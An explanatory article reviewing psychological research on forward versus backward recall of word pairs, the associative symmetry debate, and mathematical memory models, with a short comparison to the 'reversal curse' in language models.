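# Forward and Backward Recall in Human Memory, and What It Teaches About Language Models

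## What are forward and backward recall?

Forward recall and backward recall are two ways of testing memory for a pair of items. Suppose a person studies the pair stork–baby, in that order. In forward recall, an experimenter later shows "stork" and asks which word went with it. In backward recall, the experimenter shows "baby" and asks for "stork". The two tests differ only in which word is the cue (the item the experimenter shows) and which is the target (the item the person has to produce).

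Psychologists have compared forward and backward recall in various forms since the 1880s, because the comparison bears on what people store when they connect two things in memory. If studying the words "stork" and "baby" together stores only a link from "stork" to "baby", then "baby" should not bring back "stork". If it stores the two words as a unit, each should bring back the other equally well. The same comparison appeared in 2023 in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models can often complete a fact in the order in which their training text stated it, but fail when a question reverses that order.

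### The memory tasks

In paired-associate learning, people study a list of pairs, written A–B, and then take a cued-recall test, in which they are given one member of a pair and must produce the other. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002) describes the classic version. The experimenter pairs meaningful items at random, shows A and then B, and later tests each pair by giving either A or B as the cue. In a random pair such as baker–mountain, nothing about the first word suggests the second, so a person who answers "mountain" is almost certainly remembering the moment of study. Psychologists call memory for a particular event episodic memory, and general knowledge, such as what a baker does, semantic memory.

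Experimenters run the task in two main ways. In the study–test procedure, people see the whole list before they are tested with the cues. In the anticipation procedure, they see A, try to say B, find out whether they were right, and go through the list again until they know it. The choice matters a good deal when comparing forward and backward recall, because the anticipation procedure gives people repeated practice at producing B and none at producing A.

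In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed people 60 word pairs for 3.5 seconds each. At test, people saw one word and the first letter of its partner, and had five seconds to type the partner. The letter identified which partner to type, because some words belonged to two pairs. The two words of a pair had appeared together, one above the other, so "first" meant first in reading order. In other experiments, the first word disappears before the second appears. Researchers use the terms forward and backward recall for both kinds of experiment.

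Free recall has no cue. People see a list of items and then recall as many as they can in any order (Lohnas, 2022, *Free recall and memory search*). The experimenter doesn't set a direction and has to infer it from the order of the answers. For example, someone who has just recalled the fifth word may move forward to the sixth or backward to the fourth.

In serial recall, as Hurlstone defines it in *Serial Recall*, people get a new sequence of words, digits or positions and must reproduce it in its original order. In the backward version, they must reproduce it from the last item to the first. This is much more demanding than backward recall of a pair, which requires only one word. A word in the middle of a list also has neighbours on both sides, either of which may come to mind, whereas a word in a pair has a single partner. Difficulty with reversed lists is therefore weak evidence of difficulty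 with reversed pairs.

### Three things called direction

Writers on memory use "direction" to mean the order in which items were studied, the way a test runs, or a property of what the words mean, and these are easy to confuse. A test is forward if the cue is the item studied first, and backward if the cue is the item studied second. Neither the order of study nor the direction of a test depends on what the words mean.

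But even before anyone studies them, many pairs have a stronger association in one direction than the other. When people are asked for the first word that comes to mind after "stork", they are likely to say "baby", but they are very unlikely to say "stork" after "baby". Popov and colleagues give the example of "bellhop", which leads people strongly to "hotel", while "hotel" leads only weakly to "bellhop". Stork and baby therefore give four cases, since either word can come first during study and either can be the cue at test.

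| Order of study | Cue | Target | Direction of the test | Relation to the older habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stork–baby | stork | baby | forward | runs with it |
| stork–baby | baby | stork | backward | runs against it |
| baby–stork | baby | stork | forward | runs against it |
| baby–stork | stork | baby | backward | runs with it |

An experimenter who presents the pair only as stork–baby gets data for just the top two rows. If forward recall is better, the reason may be the order of study or what people already knew about storks. Showing the pair to other participants as baby–stork separates the two explanations. Robert Lockhart's 1969 study of adjective–noun pairs illustrates the risk of presenting pairs in only one order. According to Kahana, nouns were the better cues whichever word came first.

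The meaning of a word pair can depend on its order even when the association is equally strong both ways. Popov and colleagues point out that a forest hunter is someone who hunts in forests, while a hunter forest would be a forest meant for hunting. Likewise, a teacher works in a school, and a school is a workplace for a teacher. People who study related words may store the relation along with the words, so the reversed pair would be, in a sense, a different thing to remember.

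A backward test of a whole statement keeps the fact the same but leaves out a different part than the forward test does. For "John loves Mary", the backward question is "Who loves Mary?", and the answer is John. Whether Mary loves John is a separate question, since either claim can be true without the other. Statements of identity are the simplest case because the two orders are logically equivalent. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then the first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova.

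### One link or two

Two competing hypotheses describe how memory stores a studied pair, A–B. According to the associative symmetry hypothesis, studying the pair forms a single two-way association. Either item can retrieve the whole pair, so the association is always equally strong in both directions. According to the independent associations hypothesis, study forms separate links from A to B and from B to A, and experience can strengthen one without the other.

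A person might form separate forward and backward links that are equally strong on average, and would then score the same on forward and backward tests. George Wolford made this point in 1971, and Kahana later supported it with a mathematical analysis. Wolford's version of the independent associations hypothesis was also the strictest, because it treated the links as statistically independent. Knowing whether someone can get from "stork" to "baby" would then not help predict whether the same person can get from "baby" to "stork". Milder versions hold only that the links can change separately, and allow that paying attention during study might strengthen both.

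The symmetry hypothesis makes a stronger prediction than the two-link hypothesis. It implies that, apart from lapses at the test, a person who can recall a pair forward can also recall it backward. But recall can be unequal even if the link is perfectly symmetrical, because the items themselves may differ, as "stork" and "baby" do, or one may have had more practice, as B does under the anticipation procedure. Unequal recall therefore counts against symmetry only after an experimenter has ruled out such differences, and equal recall does not refute the two-link hypothesis.

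### How the dispute began

The belief that links between ideas run mainly forward is older than experimental psychology. Ebbinghaus's *Memory*, which began the experimental study of memory in 1885, included it in a law of association "which has never been disputed or doubted". Under this law, ideas that occur together or in immediate succession call each other up, more easily in the original order. Psychologists did dispute whether any link ran backward at all. Some pointed out that people who have mastered the Greek alphabet still cannot readily say it in reverse. Others needed backward links to explain voluntary movement. In their theory, a child first moves by accident and feels pleasure, and later the idea of the pleasure leads back to the idea of the movement.

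Ebbinghaus tested on himself whether learning a list in order also builds backward links between its items. He memorized six lists of sixteen nonsense syllables, and a day later learned the same syllables in reverse order, or in reverse with alternate syllables skipped. The reversed lists took less work to learn than the originals had, so he concluded that backward links exist, though they were considerably weaker than forward links across the same distance. The evidence was thin, since he ran only ten experiments with simple reversal and four with skipped syllables, and he tested relearning of whole lists rather than cueing one item with another.

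Ebbinghaus explained why the Greek alphabet never runs backward by itself. In a long series, each middle term is linked to both its neighbors, but more strongly to the one that follows, so it always brings that one to mind. In a series of only two terms, the second has no successor, so he argued that after enough repetition it will bring back the first. Kahana rightly lists Ebbinghaus among the originators of the two-link view, but Ebbinghaus's argument implies that backward recall of a pair should succeed.

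Stimulus–response psychology, dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, described learning as the strengthening of a connection from a stimulus to a response. Researchers therefore called A, the first item in a pair, the stimulus term and B, the second, the response term. The belief that forward links are stronger than backward ones fitted this view, and by Kahana's account it went largely unchallenged until the 1950s.

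The opposition came from Gestalt psychology, a school that took organised wholes, rather than separate elements, as the basic units of perception and thought. One of its founders, Wolfgang Köhler, rejected the idea that two things become associated merely because they occur close together. According to the encyclopedia entry *Köhler, Wolfgang*, he knew of no law in physics under which two things interact regardless of what they are, and saw no reason why memory should be different. He argued that people learn pairs of meaningful words more easily than pairs of nonsense syllables because they can organise the words into a whole. His examples included lake–sugar and girl–kangaroo. A reader can picture a lump of sugar dissolving in a lake. On this view, memory then keeps a single trace of the picture, with "lake" and "sugar" as regions of it, and such a trace has no obvious direction from one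 word to the other.

Köhler objected to the idea of association by mere closeness, and in 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz turned the Gestalt view into a hypothesis about the direction of recall. They argued that so many earlier studies had found better forward recall because of the anticipation procedure, which gives people practice at producing B. This practice makes B more available, meaning easier to come up with whatever the cue. Forward recall then looks better because its target is the better-practised word. They held that once the two words are equally available, the association shows no preferred direction.

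Most later studies of randomly paired words have found little or no difference between the two tests. Popov and colleagues describe a tentative consensus in favour of symmetry for unrelated words, but doubt that it extends to related ones. A survey found that nearly all demonstrations of symmetry in people were flawed, because the procedure had accidentally trained the backward direction or the two items had overlapped in time. In response, Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, removed both flaws and found that their participants still showed symmetry.

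### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by next-token prediction, training it on enormous amounts of writing to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

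A model can therefore have a fact available in two ways. Knowledge in the weights is what the model learned in training, while knowledge in context is in the text it is currently reading, such as a document a user has pasted into a chat. The nearest human comparison is between closed-book and open-book exams. Paired-associate tests are closed-book, so the fair comparison is with knowledge in the weights.

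To study what a model does with a new fact, researchers usually fine-tune it, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. They often invent the facts, so that the model's earlier training can't have included them in either order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious people, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Ebbinghaus chose nonsense syllables for much the same reason, to keep older associations out of the experiment. In fine-tuning experiments, the order of words in the training sentence corresponds to the order of study, and the question given to the model corresponds to the cue.

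The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when asked about B. It led researchers to return to the human literature because it looked like an extreme form of a backward deficit that psychologists already knew. The failure concerns knowledge in the weights; the same models reversed the sentence almost without error when it was in their context. Berglund and colleagues compared the failure with findings that people recall less well backward than forward, and added that they knew of no human effect as stark. But the human studies they cited had people recall sequences, such as strings of digits, in reverse. A fact that joins a name to a description is more like a pair, and most of the human evidence on pairs shows no backward deficit.

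## Do people recall word pairs worse backward than forward?

People who study pairs of common words usually recall about as many pairs backward as forward on a cued-recall test. Backward recall is worse in some experiments, typically by less than 10% according to Kahana, whose 2002 article reviews most of the older studies. Many of those gaps come from differences between the words, or from practice at saying only one of them, rather than from which word came first.

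### Equal scores after plain study

Much of the evidence for equal recall comes from the psychologist Bennet Murdock. Earlier experimenters had often taught people nonsense syllables by the anticipation procedure. In experiments published in 1962, 1965 and 1966, Murdock instead had people study short lists of word pairs once and then take a cued-recall test. According to Kahana, forward and backward recall were nearly identical in all of these experiments.

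Murdock also found that forward and backward recall were equal for pairs early and late in the list, for short and long delays before the test, and for pairs that people had seen once, twice or three times. Each of these conditions changes how well people remember a pair, so the equality held for both weak and strong memories.

Bruce Ekstrand reviewed the research on backward associations in 1966 and concluded that "if symmetry is not the rule, asymmetry will be very small". Kahana points out that many of the studies had used anticipation learning and had drawn the first and second items from different kinds of material. Later work showed that either choice alone produces unequal recall. Since anticipation learning favours forward recall, the studies Ekstrand reviewed probably overstated any backward deficit.

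Mandler, Rabinowitz and Simon repeated the comparison in 1981 with the ordinary study–test procedure and again found no difference. In a free-recall test, people were far more likely to recall both words of a pair than only one, which Mandler and colleagues took as a sign that the two words have equal standing in memory. The free-recall result is weaker evidence about direction than the cued test, because someone who thinks of the first word first needs only a forward link to reach the second.

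*Contiguity Effect Is Asymmetric Across Pairs, How About Within?* (Hato and Kilic, 2023) also found equal recall in both directions within a pair. People studied several lists of pairs. At the test, they saw a pair, judged whether they recognised it, and then had to think back to its list and recall another word from that list. Between neighbouring pairs, their answers leaned toward words that had come later in the list, but within a pair, the same people recalled equally well in both directions on the same kind of test. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found a forward advantage in groups of three words and in longer lists, so the result for pairs does not extend to every ordered set of words.

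In Kahana's 2002 experiment, 15 participants recalled 56.9% of pairs forward and 56.5% backward, but a sample that small could easily miss a real backward deficit of a few percentage points. The case for equality therefore rests on many experiments under different conditions, most of which should have shown a forward advantage if there were an appreciable one.

Kahana limits this claim to people who study pairs of meaningful items and know that a test may run in either direction. Someone who expects only forward tests might study differently, because they have no reason to make sure that the second word reminds them of the first.

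### Practice at saying only one of the words

The anticipation procedure is the best-understood source of backward deficits. Asch and Ebenholtz attributed the poor backward scores in earlier studies to the greater availability of the practised word, not to a weaker backward link. Their explanation is plausible partly because producing an answer is a separate task from connecting it to a cue. Psychologists of the period measured how meaningful a word was, roughly by how many associations it called up. According to *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness*, meaningfulness usually made more difference when the word was the answer than when it was the cue. Most of the experiments behind that finding used nonsense words as their least meaningful items. People have to know a nonsense word well to produce it as an answer, but not to use it as a cue when they see it.

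If availability explains the deficit, the deficit should disappear when people simply study the pairs, as Murdock's participants did, and also when both words of a pair have had the same roles during learning. Leonard Horowitz and colleagues tested the second prediction in 1966 with lists in which a word could belong to more than one pair, such as lamp–stork, stork–baby and baby–river. Here "stork" and "baby" each serve once as a cue and once as an answer, while "lamp" is only a cue and "river" is only an answer.

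After people had studied such a list, Horowitz and colleagues showed them each word and asked for two free associations to it. Kahana reports that when both words in a pair had two roles, as in stork–baby, people recalled the first word from the second as readily as the second from the first. Forward recall was easier for pairs at the ends of the chain, where only one word had two roles, and in a control condition where every word belonged to a single pair. Backward recall was worse only when the two words were unbalanced, as Asch and Ebenholtz had predicted.

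*Associative Asymmetry in S-R vs R-S Recall of Double-Function Lists* used a similar design and found the opposite. Every word appeared once as a first item and once as a second item, with a different partner each time, so the two sets of words were identical and had to be equally available. People still recalled significantly fewer pairs backward than forward, and the paper concluded that the evidence against associative symmetry was strong.

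The two results may be compatible, because the tests required different things. In a list with stork–baby and baby–river, the cue "baby" has two partners. A forward test requires "river" and a backward test requires "stork". If people have had more practice going from "baby" to "river", "river" will come to mind first and interfere with recall of "stork". Many experiments of the time used anticipation, which gives this kind of practice. Horowitz and colleagues asked for two answers, so a person who thought of "river" first could still add "stork". Their method would count a slower backward association as a success, while a test that accepts only one answer might count it as a failure.

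This explanation doesn't fully reconcile the result with the symmetry hypothesis. If stork–baby and baby–river were equally strong, and each worked equally well in both directions, "river" and "stork" would interfere with each other equally, and neither test would be harder. Something must have favoured the forward partner, even if only practice. The experiment shows that equal availability does not always make recall equal.

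In 1974, Levy and Nevill tried to avoid the availability problem by using letters and digits. They reasoned that people know these characters so well that saying them repeatedly could not make them easier to produce. With the anticipation procedure, they still found a significant backward deficit. Kahana doubts their assumption because two studies from 1988 found that people gain more from producing familiar items than unfamiliar ones. If so, anticipation would have given the second items an advantage, and the experiment could not show whether the deficit came from a weak backward link or from unequal practice.

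### Words of different kinds

Other gaps in recall arise before any practice, because some kinds of words are better cues than others. Lockhart's 1969 study found that nouns were better cues than adjectives. It also found that when a concrete noun, which names something one can see or touch, was paired with an abstract noun, the concrete noun was the better cue. Kahana emphasises that the order in which people had studied the two words made no difference.

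Either forward or backward recall can be easier. The noun is the better cue, so backward recall should be easier for an adjective–noun pair such as heavy–river, and forward recall should be easier for river–heavy.

Bartling and Thompson confirmed in 1977 that nouns were better cues than adjectives, whichever was studied first. As a control, they used the same procedure with pairs of two nouns or two adjectives, and recall was equal in both directions.

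There are two main explanations for why some words make better cues. One is that some words, such as "river", bring a picture to mind more easily than others, such as "heavy" or "justice". According to *A comparison of the effectiveness of word Imagery and meaningfulness*, being easy to picture consistently helps recall more when the word is the cue than when it is the answer, even among words of equal meaningfulness. A person who sees "river" at the test can recall the picture they formed during study and use it to remember the other word, but they may have no picture to recall for "justice".

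The other explanation is that a word's existing associates compete with the word a person is trying to recall. Kahana gives the example of a pair in which A already has five associates from everyday life and B has only two. A person who sees A at the test therefore has more competing words to get past than a person who sees B, so backward recall will be easier even if studying the pair linked the words equally in both directions. Kahana cites a 1958 experiment that fits this account, in which words with fewer associates of their own made better cues. The idea has some intuitive appeal for adjectives, since "heavy" goes with many things. But both explanations could be true, and the comparisons of nouns with adjectives can't distinguish between them.

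The findings on nouns and adjectives are mixed. *Backward recall of noun-adjective and adjective-noun paired-associate lists* (Chu, Merryman and Miller, 1976) compared people who learned noun–adjective lists with people who learned adjective–noun lists. In the first experiment, people studied until they made one perfect pass through the list, and were then tested on every pair backward. The noun–adjective group did better even though the backward test gave them adjectives as cues, which suggests that nouns are not always the better cues. In the second experiment, people had only three learning trials and then took half of the tests in each direction. The noun–adjective group did better again, by about the same amount in both directions.

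Perhaps people form a stronger association when the noun comes first, and a stronger association is easier to recall from either word. Word order would then affect learning without making recall weaker in one direction. This explanation still conflicts with Lockhart's result, in which the noun's advantage came at the test, but neither finding requires a weaker backward link.

### Deficits that follow the order of study

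A smaller set of experiments found backward deficits that neither unequal words nor unequal practice explains. Wollen, Fox and Lowry ran the clearest one in 1970. Two groups studied the same word pairs in the same order, without anticipation. Study and test trials alternated, and one group took only forward tests while the other took only backward tests. People saw one pair per second and read the pairs aloud to limit silent rehearsal. Kahana reports that the forward group remembered more words at intermediate stages of learning.

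The backward group had as many chances to say the first word of each pair as the forward group had to say the second, so unequal practice at producing the answers cannot explain the gap. The speed of presentation probably mattered, although Murdock-style experiments have found equal forward and backward recall at various presentation rates. With more time, a person can go back from the second word to the first, or form an image that includes both. At one pair per second, a person reading aloud has little time to do more than read the words in order.

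Kahana offers an explanation that keeps the link two-way. The first word of a pair can change how a person understands the second. Someone who studies the pair canoe–bank will probably take "bank" to mean the side of a river, and store "canoe" together with a riverbank. Later, "canoe" brings back the riverbank, and the person correctly says "bank". But the cue "bank" on its own may suggest a place that keeps money. Backward recall then fails because the person never linked that meaning to a canoe.

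The explanation works best for words with several meanings, and the meaning of most words shifts less than that of "bank". It also implies that a backward deficit should be larger when the second word is ambiguous, and should shrink if the experimenter makes the intended meaning clear at the test. Wollen and colleagues' result does not show whether this explanation is correct, but it is the best evidence so far that the order of study alone can make backward recall harder, at least when people have very little time.

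In 1970, Waugh reported a different deficit, in response speed. Participants learned a list of word pairs, in which each word belonged to two pairs, until they reached a set standard. After that, they went through the list 15 times forward by anticipation, then 15 times backward. They got faster over the first five or six forward rounds, but when the direction changed, their response times rose nearly to the original level.

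Heavy practice from A to B therefore made people faster in that direction, but not much faster from B to A. Backward answers were still about as fast as forward answers had been before the extra practice. What people learned in reaching the standard seems to have helped both directions about equally, and the difference between them came mainly from the later gain in speed.

Waugh similarly suggested that the association itself is two-way in memory, but that recalling and saying the answer becomes one-way with long practice. This distinction makes the symmetry hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders could attribute almost any backward deficit to performance. The distinction therefore needs independent support, such as evidence that practice at one kind of answer speeds up others that use the same association. Popov and colleagues later found that the effect of practice in one direction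 on recall in the other depends on whether the words are related.

Waugh's deficit comes more from the direction of practice than from the order of study. If people had first practised backward 15 times, their forward answers would presumably have been the slower ones. The deficits from anticipation would probably also reverse if people had to say A each time they saw B. The order of study and the direction of practice are easy to confuse because they coincide in most experiments. Of the deficits described here, only the one that Wollen, Fox and Lowry found seems to come from the order of study.

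### What an average can hide

Equal averages show that the order of study has no consistent effect on how much people recall, but individual pairs may still be easier in one direction than the other. When an experimenter pairs words at random, the better cue will come first in about half of the pairs. Forward recall will be easier for those pairs and backward recall for the others, so the differences will cancel out in the average. Aenugu and Huber, discussing Kahana's experiment, also warn that averages can mislead because of random differences between people and between word pairs.

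An average can also hide a deficit that appears only at certain stages of learning or in certain measures. Wollen and colleagues found a gap at intermediate stages. Waugh's participants had already learned the pairs, so counting correct answers could have missed the change in their speed.

As Wolford pointed out, equal average scores forward and backward are consistent with either one link or two. Suppose a person studies 100 pairs and would get half of them right whether tested forward or backward. If a single two-way link serves both tests, the same 50 pairs succeed in both directions. If the two directions depend on independent links, about 25 pairs succeed in both directions, 25 only forward, 25 only backward and 25 in neither.

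To tell the two hypotheses apart, an experimenter has to look at individual pairs, and Kahana did so by testing each pair twice.

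## How can a memory store a pair so that either word brings back the other?

The one-link and two-link hypotheses don't specify how a memory gets from one word to the other. Since the 1970s, psychologists have written mathematical models that do, each with a rule for storing a pair and a rule for retrieving with a cue. Kahana analysed the main ones. Some allow only a two-way link and others allow two separate links, but each kind can reproduce the other's average scores.

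### Words as lists of numbers

Most of these models represent a word as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations* (Howard, 2022) suggests picturing each number as the activity of one neuron in a large population, so that every word has its own pattern of activity. The similarity of two words is their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. "Couch" and "sofa" should have a larger inner product than "couch" and "rutabaga".

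Working models use hundreds of numbers per word, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Word | Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| stork | *a* | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| baby | *b* | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| lamp | *c* | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| river | *d* | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

Each word's vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the vector of any other word. Vectors with an inner product of 0 are orthogonal, which here means that the words have nothing in common.

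### A matrix that works in one direction

To store the pair stork–baby, the simplest model multiplies every number in "baby" by every number in "stork" and puts the products in a grid, or matrix. For example, row 2, column 3 holds the second number of "baby" times the third number of "stork". This matrix is the outer product of the two vectors, written *ba*′, where the prime means that *a* is written as a row.

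```
 0.25   0.25   0.25   0.25
-0.25  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25
 0.25   0.25   0.25   0.25
-0.25  -0.25  -0.25  -0.25
```

To retrieve a word, the model takes the inner product of the cue with each row. With "stork" as the cue, the four rows give 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which is the vector for "baby". With "baby" as the cue, the positive and negative products in every row cancel, so the output is four zeros.

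Multiplying *ba*′ by *a* gives *b* times the inner product of *a* with itself, which is 1, so "stork" brings back "baby". Multiplying it by *b* gives *b* times the inner product of *a* and *b*, which is 0, so "baby" brings back nothing. If the two words were slightly similar, the second result would be a faint copy of "baby", so the cue would bring back itself and not "stork". Psychologists call this memory heteroassociative because one pattern retrieves a different one.

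The same matrix can hold many pairs, because the model simply adds their outer products together: *W* = Σ *ba*′, where Σ means a sum over all the pairs in the list. Adding lamp–river to stork–baby gives this matrix:

```
 0.5   0.5    0     0
-0.5  -0.5    0     0
  0     0    0.5   0.5
  0     0   -0.5  -0.5
```

"Stork" still returns "baby" and "lamp" returns "river", although each pair contributed to all sixteen cells. "Baby" and "river" still return nothing.

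Retrieval is perfect here only because the words are orthogonal. If "stork" and "lamp" had a similarity of 0.4, the cue "stork" would return "baby" plus 0.4 of "river". Memory researchers call this unwanted part crosstalk. Howard explains that every extra pair adds some noise, so the model predicts that each pair will be harder to recall from a longer list. Studying a pair twice adds its outer product twice, which doubles the strength of the answer.

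In a rough biological reading, each cell of the matrix stands for a synapse, the connection from one neuron to another, and the outer product strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. This is called Hebbian learning, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Howard calls the scheme "a grotesque oversimplification" of the brain, but one simple enough to test against behaviour.

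The matrix can still get from "baby" back to "stork" if it is read by columns instead of rows. Taking the inner product of "baby" with each column of either matrix above gives 0.5 four times, which is the vector for "stork". Engineers call a matrix used in both ways a bidirectional associative memory. *The Quantum Binding Problem in the Context of Associative Memory* describes using the reverse reading to check an answer. The memory goes back from the answer to the cue it belongs to and compares that with the cue actually given.

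So a memory that works in only one direction may be limited only by how it is read. But in neurons, a synapse passes signals from the first cell to the second, so reading by columns would require a second set of connections running the other way.

### Two links with separate strengths

The obvious repair is to store that second set. The model adds a backward outer product, *ab*′, and gives each direction its own weight:

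*W* = Σ (*p* *ba*′ + *q* *ab*′)

If the words are orthogonal, cue *a* now returns *b* at strength *p*, and cue *b* returns *a* at strength *q*. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, "stork" brings back "baby" twice as strongly as "baby" brings back "stork".

Kahana let the two weights, *p* and *q*, vary from pair to pair, as they would if some pairs got more attention than others. Under the strict independent associations hypothesis, *p* and *q* are uncorrelated, and in its traditional form, *p* is also larger on average. Under the associative symmetry hypothesis, the weights are equal on average and perfectly correlated. Milder versions of the two-link view fall in between.

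A model with two free weights can fit a forward advantage, a backward advantage or no difference at all, so none of these results gives it much support.

### One pattern for the whole pair

An autoassociative memory stores a pattern by linking it to itself, so that part of the pattern can retrieve the whole. To store a pair in this way, the model first adds the two vectors and then takes the outer product of the sum with itself, (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)′. "Stork" plus "baby" is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the matrix is:

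```
1  0  1  0
0  0  0  0
1  0  1  0
0  0  0  0
```

The rows give 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the whole pair, whether the cue is "stork" or "baby." Subtracting the cue leaves its partner. This is close to the single trace that the Gestalt psychologists had in mind.

Multiplying out the brackets shows what the matrix contains:

(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)′ = *aa*′ + *ab*′ + *ba*′ + *bb*′

The two middle terms are the backward and forward links from the previous model, with equal weights. The outer terms link each word to itself. The backward and forward links stay equal even when the words get unequal attention. For example, doubling the contribution of "stork" gives 4*aa*′ + 2*ab*′ + 2*ba*′ + *bb*′, where both links have a weight of 2.

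Two links that are always equal in strength are hard to distinguish from one. *An Autoassociative Neural Network Model of Paired-Associate Learning* (Rizzuto and Kahana, 2001) uses this fact to cover both hypotheses, one link or two, with a single network. When the network's forward and backward strengths are equal, it amounts to a single autoassociative memory. When they differ, it has two distinct links.

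Aenugu and Huber (2021), in *Asymmetric Weights and Retrieval Practice in an Autoassociative Neural Network Model*, simulate recall of word pairs with a network of 140 nodes, 70 for each word of a pair. Each word is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. Any two nodes are connected by two weights, one in each direction, and studying a pair updates each weight with some probability. For weights between the two words, the simulation draws a forward and a backward probability for each pair, and one parameter sets how closely these agree. To test recall, it fixes the cue's 70 nodes and starts the other 70 at random. It then repeatedly picks one of those other 70, adds up the weighted input from all 140 nodes, and sets the node to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. The word counts as recalled if the pattern matches the target almost perfectly within 800 steps.

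The simple matrix returns a blend of the right answer and crosstalk. A network that settles step by step can clean up that blend into one stored pattern, even when the words resemble each other.

Aenugu and Huber found a flaw in the original design, which always used the same 70 nodes for the left-hand word. This made left-hand words interfere with each other but not with right-hand words, a pattern that human memory doesn't seem to show. Aenugu and Huber instead assigned the nodes at random for each pair. Rizzuto and Kahana reported that their network fitted human data best with highly correlated strengths, but Aenugu and Huber dispute this.

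### Convolution

Bennet Murdock, whose experiments supplied much of the evidence for equal recall, preferred convolution to the outer product, as did Janet Metcalfe in her CHARM model. Convolution uses the same products but adds them along the diagonals of the grid, like long multiplication without carrying. For example, the convolution of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is (3, 10, 8), because 1 × 3 = 3, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, and 2 × 4 = 8.

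Swapping the two vectors gives (3, 10, 8) again, so *a* ∗ *b* = *b* ∗ *a*, just as 12 × 34 equals 34 × 12. An outer product does change, because swapping the vectors turns its rows into columns. Convolution adds together the outer product's cells that trade places, so the order doesn't affect the result. A memory that stores pairs only in this way cannot make one direction of recall stronger than the other, and Kahana treats it as the purest form of the symmetry hypothesis.

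Retrieval uses a matching operation called correlation, which slides the cue along the stored vector and takes an inner product at each position. The result is a noisy version of the partner, partly because the memory is much smaller than a matrix. For words of 301 numbers, the length Kahana used in simulations, a convolution has 601 cells, compared with 90,601 for a matrix.

### SAM: a table of strengths

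Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's model SAM, described in *Search of Associative Memory* (1981), uses a table of strengths instead of vectors. Each row is a cue, each column is the stored record of a word, and each entry determines how readily that cue leads to that record. Stork→baby and baby→stork have separate entries.

In the original SAM model, studied words enter a short-term store that holds about four at a time. The model has a link in each direction between two words, and both links strengthen in proportion to the time the words spend in the store together. Study therefore always strengthens the link from "baby" to "stork" and the link from "stork" to "baby" by the same amount.

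At the test, a person uses the cue word together with the context, meaning the time, the place and the general situation of studying the list. Retrieval has two stages:

1. In sampling, the model multiplies a record's strength to the word by its strength to the context. The chance of landing on that record is its product divided by the sum of the products for all records.
2. In recovery, the person tries to turn the sampled record into a word. The chance of success is 1 − e^−*S*, where *S* is the record's strength to the word plus its strength to the context. Two strengths of 0.5 give a chance of about 63%.

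Successful recall then strengthens the entry from the cue to the recalled word, but not the entry in the opposite direction. So the links in SAM can start equal and become unequal if people practise in only one direction.

Equal forward and backward links fit free recall poorly, since people who have just recalled a word are about twice as likely to go on to the next word in the list as to the one before. Kahana (1996), in *Associative retrieval processes in free recall*, fitted SAM to data from one of Murdock's experiments with 30-word lists, and the standard version failed to reproduce this forward bias at all. A revised version with separate parameters for the two directions, estimated at 0.626 forward and 0.420 backward, fit much better, reducing the measure of misfit for the order of recall from 1,169 to 251. But the revision also changed the size of the short-term store, the rule for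 displacing words from it, and the attention given to early words, so the improvement can't be credited to separate links alone. Separate links also describe the forward bias without explaining it, since nothing in SAM requires the forward parameter to be larger.

### Unequal recall from a symmetric memory

Kahana showed that a real difference between forward and backward recall doesn't necessarily refute a symmetric memory, even though such a memory can't make one link stronger than the other. Kahana called this problem model mimicry.

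An autoassociative matrix is symmetric, so the amount of "baby" in what "stork" returns always equals the amount of "stork" in what "baby" returns, whatever else the matrix contains. If recall is better in one direction, the difference has to come from the rest of the output or from how a person gets from the output to a spoken word.

Competition from prior associates is the first possibility. Take Kahana's case, with five for A and two for B, and suppose that all the old links are as strong as the new one and that none of the associates connects A to B. The memory then holds eight pairs, each in the autoassociative form, and if all the words are orthogonal the two cues return:

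- A returns 6*a* + *b* + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅
- B returns 3*b* + *a* + *y*₁ + *y*₂

Here *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the associates of A, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are those of B. The cue comes back strongly because it belongs to several pairs, but it is easy to rule out as an answer. The target comes back at a strength of exactly 1 in both directions, but it is one of six equally strong candidates in the forward test and one of three in the backward test. A person who guessed among them would be right twice as often going backward.

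Kahana confirmed the effect by simulating both an autoassociative matrix and Metcalfe's convolution model, using a vocabulary of 50 fairly similar words. Each run stored the old associates, then the new pair with about a tenth of its features missing, and then tested recall with each word of the pair as the cue. Over 2,000 runs for each combination, recall was equal in both directions when the two words had the same number of associates. Otherwise, it was worse when the cue was the word with more associates.

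The simulated interference was probably far larger than in people, who seldom answer "baby" just after learning stork–mountain. Kahana suggests that context helps, and SAM's sampling rule shows how. Suppose each old associate is as strongly tied to the cue word as the target is, but only a tenth as strongly tied to the study session. The chance of sampling the target is then 1/1.5, or 67%, from A and 1/1.2, or 83%, from B. Forward recall is still worse than backward recall, but no longer by half.

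A word has the same prior associates whether it is studied first or second, so this explanation fits Lockhart's finding that nouns are better cues than adjectives in either order. It doesn't explain the experiment by Wollen, Fox and Lowry, in which the gap seemed to depend on the order of study.

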